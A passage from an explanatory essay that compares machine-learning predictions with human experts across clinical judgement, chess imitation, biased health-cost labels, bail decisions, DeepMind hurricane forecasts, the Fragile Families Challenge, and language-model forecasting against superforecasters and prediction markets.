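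All of these methods did worse than a formula based on real diagnoses, which adds three of the scores, subtracts two others and had an accuracy of 0.44. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation explained, which was 8% for the typical psychologist, 10% for the typical imitation, 12% for the average of all 29 and 19% for the formula based on diagnoses. The diagnoses were also human judgements, but presumably by people who had met the patients. The psychologists had the information on the questionnaire but weighted it badly. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception, a model of them will reproduce it.

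### Chess players who make different mistakes

A neural network can do something similar with a crowd of experts. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to imitate chess players using games from the website Lichess. The networks learned to continue written records of games, without being given the rules or shown a board. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players rated up to 1300, and a third on players rated up to 1500.

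The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, but only when the researchers changed how the networks chose their moves.

A trained network gives each possible move a probability, based on how often people would play it. A setting called temperature controls how the network uses these probabilities to choose a move. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as the players would, including blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, such a network can't outperform the best player it imitates, because its expected result is the average of all the players' results. At a temperature near zero, the network nearly always plays the most probable move, which amounts to taking a majority vote.

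Suppose 40% of players find the right move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among ten blunders. Each blunder gets 6% of the votes, so the right move wins even though most players get the position wrong. If that 60% all choose the same blunder, that blunder wins. When most players are wrong, the vote can therefore pick the right move only if their mistakes differ.

This may be why the network trained on players up to 1500 failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that players' moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a player rated 1500 compared with one rated 2000. With only three networks, this remains a hypothesis. They also say that the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

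Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* how accurate a majority vote can be when errors are independent. They trained a small language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts about a fictional world and was wrong about the rest. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly. They also describe two ways a model can surpass individual experts without relying on independent errors. If people write mostly about what they know, a model can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers. It may also combine facts from different experts to answer a question none of them could answer alone.

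But removing random errors and pooling knowledge can't add information that none of the experts used, such as whatever the radiologists overlooked in painful knees. A network that imitates fund managers has the same limit.

### When the outcome stands for the wrong thing

Outcome labels avoid that limit, but they can mislead in other ways. For example, the recorded outcome may be a convenient proxy for what people want to predict.

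In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, reported serious racial bias in a commercial algorithm. Many American health systems use such algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give extra care. This one predicted each patient's medical costs over the coming year. Cost looks like a sensible label because sicker patients cost more on average and insurers already have the figures.

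The algorithm predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were more ill. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less because they received less care. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, even if, like this one, it doesn't use race as an input.

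The researchers estimate that removing the bias would raise the share of automatically selected patients who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors, who made many of the final enrolment decisions, corrected only a small part of the bias.

Obermeyer and colleagues recommend changing the label. They trained three new models on the same patients, each with a different label, and compared the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores from each model. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of this group were Black. The share was 21.0% when the label was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, which better care might avoid, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients than the one trained on total cost, but better at finding ill ones. The algorithm's manufacturer then worked with the researchers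 on a label that combined health and cost. This cut the measure of bias by 84% in the manufacturer's national data.

Pain is a flawed label for knee damage in a similar way, because it also reflects things outside the knee. Pierson's network could predict only the part of pain that shows on an X-ray, which limits the problem.

### When people decide which outcomes exist

The other problem is that outcomes may be recorded only for cases that someone selected. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem for bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges should consider only whether the defendant would fail to return to court. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody can observe whether they would have returned.

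This makes the records misleading. Suppose judges release young defendants only if a parent comes to court, and the data doesn't include who came. The young people with recorded outcomes would be unusually reliable. A model trained on these records would rate young defendants as safe, and might recommend releasing those whom judges had good reason to jail. Share prices mostly avoid this problem because exchanges record them whether or not a particular investor buys, though a database that leaves out bankrupt companies would have it too.

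The researchers used records of arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013 and trained a model made of many small decision trees, not a deep network. Their solution relies on some judges being stricter than others and on cases being assigned to judges almost at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges released and asked which of them a stricter court should jail. These defendants' outcomes are known, so the method doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done. Stricter judges jailed an extra 13 defendants in every 100 and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of the model's predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an extra 6.3 in every 100.

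Estimating what would happen if the model replaced the judges entirely does require guesses, because the model would release some people whom judges jailed. The researchers filled in the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released. They estimated that the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. These figures assume that judges saw nothing important that is missing from the data. The working paper tests this assumption and finds a similar pattern even if hidden differences between jailed and released defendants are fairly large.

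The team also repeated Goldberg's experiment with the judges. They trained a model to predict whether a judge would release each defendant, then ranked defendants for release by that prediction. The model beat the judges by a wide margin, although the judges could see the defendants and it could not. When judges departed from their usual rule, for reasons such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, their decisions were worse on average. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to the long-standing finding in finance that share prices respond to noise as if it were information.

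## Hurricane tracks and family life outcomes

Trading on a forecast can spoil it for stock prices, but not for hurricane tracks or children's school grades. Deep learning has predicted hurricane tracks very well but school grades poorly. A neural network from Google DeepMind now predicts where hurricanes will go more accurately than the US government's specialists do. When 160 teams of researchers tried to predict how American children and their parents would be doing six years later, even the best forecasts were poor.

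### How DeepMind's model learns the weather

Conventional weather models start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations that govern how air and heat move. DeepMind's network learns from past weather what tends to happen next, with none of those equations built in.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. Each snapshot gives six quantities at 13 heights, plus six more at the surface, for every point on a grid with a spacing of about 28 km, or roughly 87 million numbers in total. The software then feeds the prediction back in as if it were an observation, and 60 of these steps make a 15-day forecast.

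The training labels are outcome labels, since they record what the weather did next. Most come from a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. The network therefore still depends on physics models for its training data, and also for the snapshots each forecast starts from.

Those snapshots leave out a lot, so the same snapshot can lead to different weather. To cover the possibilities, the network makes many forecasts. For each one, the software feeds in a fresh set of random numbers that slightly alters the whole network. In training, it makes two forecasts at a time and scores them at every point on the grid:

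score = average distance of the two forecasts from the truth − half the distance between them

A lower score is better. With the first term alone, the network would learn to predict the median every time, like any network trained on absolute error. The second term lowers the score when the two forecasts differ. On average, a network scores best when its forecasts vary as much as the weather does from that starting point.

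Forecasting models need extra data on hurricanes because hurricanes are rare and cover only a small part of the globe. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature*, reports that the team trained its model of cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Experts compile such records after a storm has ended, using all the measurements and some judgement to determine where it went, which does not require them to forecast its path.

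For storms from 2023 and 2024, three-day forecasts from DeepMind's model were about as accurate as other leading models' two-day forecasts, for both track and strength. The strength forecasts surprised scientists because a hurricane's strength depends on processes near its core, and specialists had assumed that a model needed a very fine grid to capture them. DeepMind's grid is 100 times coarser than those of traditional models, and the company says it doesn't fully understand why the forecasts are so good.

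### What the human forecasters do

Every six hours, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and peak wind speed for up to five days ahead. Its forecasters begin with guidance from many models. Some solve physical equations, some use statistics from past storms, and consensus aids combine other models' forecasts. One consensus aid, HCCA, weights models by their past performance and is designed to correct their biases.

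The forecasters then decide how far to trust each model. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Forecasters blend the models that seem to suit a storm. They also use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure, which Brown says an algorithm does not do.

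Forecasters also deliberately change their forecasts slowly. Evacuations are expensive, so a forecaster who sees the models shift wants to know the shift will last before moving the official track. According to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the NHC knows that it gives up some accuracy for this consistency.

The NHC began using AI models in late June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its consensus aids in 2026, so comparing its forecasts with DeepMind's does not test people working unaided. If the official forecast is less accurate than DeepMind's, the forecasters have usually seen DeepMind's forecast and departed from it.

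### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the NHC's review of its own 2025 forecasts, compares the two on the same set of forecasts. The table gives the average distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). The baseline is a simple statistical formula that uses the storm's current motion and the typical behaviour of past storms, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere.

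| Days ahead | Atlantic: baseline | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: baseline | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 31 | 26 | 72 | 27 | 28 |
| 2 | 191 | 49 | 41 | 149 | 41 | 39 |
| 3 | 294 | 81 | 67 | 231 | 53 | 45 |
| 4 | 377 | 114 | 112 | 323 | 78 | 57 |
| 5 | 429 | 169 | 173 | 404 | 112 | 87 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the NHC's at three days, which Cangialosi and colleagues call "slightly" better. The NHC was ahead by 3% at five days, but that gap means little because the comparison uses 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms, so their errors are far from independent. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's largest advantage was 27%, at four days.

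People did better at forecasting hurricane strength. In the Atlantic, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) and DeepMind were about equally accurate at most lead times, but in the eastern Pacific the NHC's wind forecasts were more accurate at every lead time.

The season's most destructive storm was Melissa, which hit Jamaica with winds of 185 mph. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a week before landfall the models predicted different paths, and that DeepMind's model correctly predicted both the path and the extreme strength. Slides from NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, show that the forecasters also did well, with the official forecast only 11 nautical miles off four days before landfall. The slides describe DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa as comparable or slightly better.

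DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm tracks grew in 2026. WPLG Local 10 reports that up to September 6, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% more accurate than the NHC's. The two were again about level on storm strength, and HCCA beat both. These figures must come mostly from the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists only ten named storms in the Atlantic all season, and the only hurricane among them, Isaias, came in October. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) quotes NOAA figures showing 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific.

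Isaias was another success for DeepMind. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning, while conventional models at first predicted southeastern Louisiana. The storm came ashore in the Panhandle, near Destin. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) adds that the main physics-based models also predicted that it would arrive at least a day later than it did. After Isaias, DeepMind's track forecasts for the season as a whole were still more accurate than the NHC's.

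DeepMind's forecast is not always more useful than the NHC's, even though its average error is lower. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track errors were much smaller overall, but its forecasts kept shifting. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the figures, thought the NHC had settled on the right track sooner.

Not every network trained on past weather does this well. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well, but simple averages from past storms would have been more accurate than its predictions of strength. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the strength error by a factor of three when they applied it to the 2025 storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) finds that recent AI models that produce many forecasts can also beat conventional models on a cyclone's location but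 still have biases in its strength.

### How chaos limits forecasts

Even a perfect model couldn't forecast the weather indefinitely, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Two almost identical states grow apart until they are no more alike than any two days from the same season. No one can measure the atmosphere exactly, so every forecast starts from a slightly wrong state.

Suppose the starting error is e and it doubles every d days. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches L, it lasts for

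d × log₂(L/e) days

The logarithm makes progress expensive. Halving the starting error adds d days, and halving it again adds only another d.

DeepMind's Atlantic track errors in 2025 grew at roughly this kind of steady rate. They rose from 26 nautical miles at one day to 173 at five, about 60% a day, which means doubling every day and a half. (In the eastern Pacific they grew more slowly, and some of the growth in both places comes from flaws in the model and not from chaos.)

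In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found a similar rate for ordinary weather. Using physics models, they estimated that making starting errors ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. Ten times smaller is about 3.3 halvings, so each halving adds about a day and a half. They estimated the limit at around two weeks, because errors in the smallest features of the weather grow fastest, so removing them gains very little time.

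That limit may be too pessimistic. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind network, until its forecasts fitted what happened next. The adjusted forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. A real forecaster can't make these adjustments without knowing the later weather, and they may have partly made up for errors in the network. But the result suggests that better starting conditions could improve forecasts more than the physics models imply.

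### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test of whether researchers can predict how people's lives turn out. The test used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Interviewers had collected data at each child's birth and at ages one, three, five and nine.

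The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 families. They also supplied the results of the next round of interviews, at age 15, for half of the families. The task was to predict six of those results for the others:

- the child's grades
- the child's "grit", a measure of perseverance
- the household's material hardship, such as trouble paying bills
- eviction from the home
- a layoff of the child's main caregiver
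- the caregiver's participation in job training

This was a strict out-of-sample test, because the organisers withheld the final answers. The 160 teams that submitted valid entries used methods ranging from linear regression to complex machine learning.

The best R² was about 23% for material hardship, 19% for grades, 6% for grit, 5% for eviction and job training, and 3% for layoffs. Even an R² of 23%, compared with 1% in the earlier share-price example, makes the typical error only 12% smaller than predicting the average for every family.

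The organisers also fitted a regression with four variables. Three were the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this regression, even though they could use thousands more variables. Because the organisers picked the best of 160 entries for each outcome, luck probably inflated the winning scores a little.

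The four-variable regression is similar to the hurricane baseline, which also combines typical behavior with the most recent observations. For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, DeepMind's error was 77% smaller than that baseline's. No team in the Challenge came close to improving on the regression by that much.

Salganik and colleagues found that the size of a team's error depended strongly on which family it was predicting and only weakly on the technique it used. When a child did unexpectedly well or badly at school, nearly all the teams failed to predict it.

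### Why the families were hard to predict

For *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length to look for reasons why predictions of children's grades had gone wrong.

They divide prediction error into irreducible noise and learning error, which comes from having too few examples. The interviews pointed to several sources of irreducible noise. Some events that changed a child's life happened after the age-nine interview, so no question at that interview could have captured them. Other things had already happened, but the survey had no questions about them. It also recorded some things too crudely, for example when one answer covered very different situations.

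Data on more families would reduce the learning error, but it would not help with an event that hasn't happened yet. Lundberg and colleagues expect many life outcomes to stay unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

*Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger dataset, the national registers of Denmark, a country of about six million people. The researchers represented each person's life as a sequence of dated events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change of income. They trained a transformer called life2vec on these sequences, much as engineers train a language model on sentences, and then trained it further to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within the next four years.

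Life2vec was about 11% better than the strongest alternative tested, so the order and detail of events held some predictive information that simpler models had missed. Its accuracy was still modest, at 0.41 on a measure similar to a correlation, where guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. Squaring that gives about 17%, close to the best score for grades in the Challenge, though the two aren't strictly comparable because life2vec's score is for yes-or-no predictions. Early death may also be easier to predict than grades, since it often follows an illness that is already in the register.

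Predicting the same outcome from both kinds of data would be more informative. Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) designed a contest to do this, which they describe in *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data in a Data Challenge to Predict Fertility*. Teams had to predict who in the Netherlands would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data from 2020 and earlier. One dataset was a detailed survey of a few thousand people and the other was the register of the whole population. The survey asks people whether they intend to have children, and the register's size can't make up for lacking this information. The register can show that a couple has moved in together, but not that they are trying for a baby.

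### Why storms are easier than families

DeepMind had an advantage over the teams in the Challenge because its network could also learn from ordinary weather. The winds that steer a hurricane follow the same physics on days without one, so every six-hour step in the record is a useful example at about a million points on the globe. Ferran Alet, who leads DeepMind's cyclone work, told AFP that the company uses the same model for hurricanes and everyday weather. The number of storms doesn't explain DeepMind's success, since its records cover nearly 5,000 of them, not many more than the 4,242 families in the Challenge. Teams in the Challenge had about 2,100 families with known outcomes, or one family for every six variables. Life2vec comes closer to DeepMind's approach, since it learned from the lives of people in general before it learned to predict deaths.

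Storms were also measured much better than families. Satellites, aircraft and weather stations continuously measure many of the things that determine what the atmosphere does next. The family survey relied on what people remembered and chose to report, and even the grades were reported by the children. DeepMind's network only has to learn what happens over short steps, which it can then chain together. The teams had to predict outcomes at age 15 from data that ended at age nine, with no data on the years in between.

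A network can still learn something about a storm in 2026 from one in the 1980s, even in a warmer climate, because the laws of physics don't change. The causes of eviction, however, change with rents, laws and the job market, so the models from the Challenge would probably do worse on children born a decade later. These changes can't explain the poor results in the Challenge itself, because the training and test families lived through the same years.

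The share of irreducible noise is harder to compare. For a hurricane three days away it must be small, since DeepMind's forecasts already remove most of the baseline's error, and it grows with every extra day. For the families, the best R² of 23% shows that at least that much of the variation in hardship was predictable. The other 77% isn't necessarily noise, even though 160 teams did no better than about that level. Hurricane experts have been too pessimistic in this way before. Google's *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones* describes a leading specialist who had written a paper suggesting that track prediction might have reached its limits, but who called the performance of an early version of DeepMind's model potentially revolutionary.

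## Forecasting world events against the best human forecasters

Wars, elections and central bank decisions have little in common, unlike hurricanes, which all obey the same physics, or the families in the Challenge, who all answered the same survey. People who forecast such events read the news, look for comparable cases and use their judgement. Superforecasters are people selected for exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, so they are much harder to match than a typical person. The best AI systems have recently become about as accurate as superforecasters. Neither group has convincingly beaten the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on the same events.

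### Scoring a probability

A forecasting question needs a deadline and a clear rule for settling it. For example, Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15, 2026. Forecasters answer with a probability. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

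Even a perfect forecaster can't score zero on uncertain events. If an event has a true chance of 70%, the perfect forecast is 70%. It scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so the average is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

That 0.21 is irreducible noise. A forecaster who gives a different probability q scores 0.21 + (q − 0.7)² on average, so saying 90% is as bad as saying 50%.

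The noise also makes differences in skill hard to detect. When the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% averages a score of 0.22, only 0.01 worse than one who says 70%. Telling the two apart would take about 660 independent questions by the standard used earlier for share forecasts (a test at the 5% significance level that detects a real difference 80% of the time).

Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some sets are harder. For example, prices on the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.151 on one of the test sets below and 0.189 on another. Polymarket users trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents works as a forecast of about 70%.

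### How a language model learns to forecast

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. Researchers can then train them on resolved questions, whose answers are now known. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe a method that works roughly like this:

1. Software freezes a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and writes a yes-or-no question about something that should happen later.
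2. The model gets the question and information from before the cutoff, reasons in writing and ends with a probability. It makes four separate attempts.
3. A different language model reads later news and records whether the event happened.
4. Each attempt earns a reward, the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. As with the Brier score, an honest probability earns the best reward on average.
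5. The training software adjusts the weights so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

No one labels which arguments were good. Comparing four attempts at the same question reduces the effect of luck, because only the differences between their scores affect the model's weights, and all four tend to score badly when something unlikely happens.

The events had already happened when training began, so the researchers didn't have to wait for the outcomes. They used only events that resolved after the model's original training data ended, because the model might have read about earlier ones, a problem called look-ahead bias.

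A model with 32 billion weights was trained on 5,120 questions and tested on 293 later ones from Metaculus. Training improved its Brier score from 0.247, barely better than always saying 50%, to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many weights scored 0.211 without this training. The median of seven forecasts from the smaller model before training scored 0.239, so averaging out inconsistent answers doesn't explain most of the improvement. Calibration also improved, with the average gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened falling from 22 percentage points to 10.

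All four authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting models. Three of the five researchers behind an earlier study, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), also work there. The team trained a smaller model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 generated by software. On 1,265 later questions, a combination of seven of the model's forecasts scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

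The 2025 study also shows how this kind of training can go wrong. With a standard method, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. That method divided the rewards for each question by how much they varied, which weakened the penalty for a rare, very confident mistake. Without that step, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 8%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for this. They also showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it would start to memorise the answers and make forecasts that were too certain.

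Despite its worse Brier score, the model made money in simulated betting against Polymarket. It bought one contract per question, on whichever side its forecast favoured, and earned $52 on a total stake of $433. A less accurate forecaster can still profit because a bet only has to be on the right side of the price. If the market price implies 50%, the model forecasts 90% and the true probability is 60%, the model is much less accurate than the market, but buying at 50 cents still earns an average of 10 cents per contract.

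If the bets were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14, so $52 would be hard to explain by luck alone. But some of the questions probably depended on the same events, which makes luck a bigger factor. The simulation also assumed that every trade went through within a cent of the last quoted price. o1 earned $39 without this training, so the training can't account for most of the $52.

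### Training the search for evidence

In both of these studies, the model read information that other software had already gathered. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to find information itself. For each of 2,113 Polymarket questions, it could run up to three web searches, read pages and look up financial data before giving a probability. Filters removed anything published after the cutoff date. The reward was 1 minus the Brier score, so a search raised the reward only if it improved the forecast.

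Training reduced the average number of attempted searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. On 265 test questions, the model scored 0.254 (lower is better), slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other commercial models. The 0.002 gap is far too small to show which model is better, although Afifi and colleagues present the result as beating frontier models. Both models would have scored better, at 0.25, by answering 50% every time.

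The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%. But the market scored 0.189 on the same questions. When the researchers gave the models the market price, all of their forecasts moved towards it and scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and no model reliably beat the market. Adding the price improved the scores several times as much as any training did.

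*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids look-ahead bias by training on events that haven't happened yet. Every evening its software collects questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model searches the web and makes forecasts, and the software stores the model's reasoning. The next evening the software looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the model's weights. Three open models became more accurate over successive rounds. One drawback is that a system on a daily cycle learns mostly about events one day ahead.

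### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knew when they were set. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly published figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the leading language models.

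By July 2026 the superforecasters' lead had almost disappeared. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to decide the final answer. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. For the other systems this was 14% to 16%, so they could easily be slightly less accurate than superforecasters.

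Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement than dataset questions, where computers have a big advantage because they can look up a lot of data.

The human scores in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty. It warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

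Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that the institute compared constantly improving machines with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated them. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in, and Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams did better than individuals. It had already complained, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that developers can now prepare for the dataset questions because the sources and formats are public.

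These are fair criticisms of the claim that AI matches superforecasters at their best. The institute had already acknowledged that its human baseline was old and described its results as parity, not a win for AI. A new round would provide newer data, but it would not address the lack of teamwork unless the institute also let the superforecasters work together.

### Metaculus's professionals against bots

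Metaculus compares forecasts by bots, its term for automated forecasters, with up-to-date human forecasts. Each season, ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site answer some of the same questions as the bots. The bots don't have access to the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so the selection doesn't give the bot team an unfair advantage. It then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

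The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | Bots' score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
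| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that if the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the bots gave it about 41%. A score of −0.26 would mean the two forecasts were almost identical.

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 had a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a lead at least that large 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal, because a calculation from the p-value shows that the true gap could be about six points in either direction. The data is also too noisy to show whether the bots improved between spring and summer, though their improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be luck.

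Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, and most of them were much weaker than the top ten bots.

In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though 21 numerical questions are too few to be confident about this.

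In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date and said the professionals had won every season "by a large margin". That was a reasonable description of the 2024 and 2025 seasons, but not of either season in 2026.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a plausible explanation for the improvement. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. People often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

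Alexander (2026) agrees in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top people on ordinary questions. But experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Both people and AI systems have also underestimated progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year, but AI solved one in September.

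### Has anyone beaten the market price?

A model that matches superforecasters meets the expert standard, the second of the three meanings of "outperform" described earlier. Beating the market price is harder. ForecastBench's market questions come with a recent price, so a forecaster can score well by repeating it. Good Judgment complains that some language models do this. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

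In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether forecasters add anything to the market price. Of 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, 442 were reliably less accurate than the market, and none was reliably more accurate after correcting for the number tested. Two, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, looked significantly better before that correction. But about 90 forecasters were not clearly worse than the market, and luck would make about two of them look significantly better even if none had a real advantage.

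Dominus thinks these two deserve more credit than that, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Taken individually, the p-values were 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. This argument is weak for Cassi, since the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for doing well on the same leaderboard. It is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but their result is based on only 57 market questions.

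The forecasters also seem to have been compared with the market price on the day forecasts were due, although the price they saw was ten days old by then. The newer price had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older one, so someone who copied the older price would have looked worse than the market. The scores may therefore understate how much Cassi and the superforecasters added to the information they were given.

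Most systems would have scored higher by repeating the price unchanged. That would have scored about 70.9 on the institute's 100-point scale, where always saying 50% scores 50. The institute runs its own simple models with and without the price, and they typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. In August 2026 the superforecasters were at 75.6 and Cassi at 76.6.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so copying alone doesn't explain how the top systems performed against them. One superforecaster wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right". Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) tries to measure how much information each forecaster adds to the price. It finds that leading language models added almost none over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round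 that included them. The paper came out before the July results.

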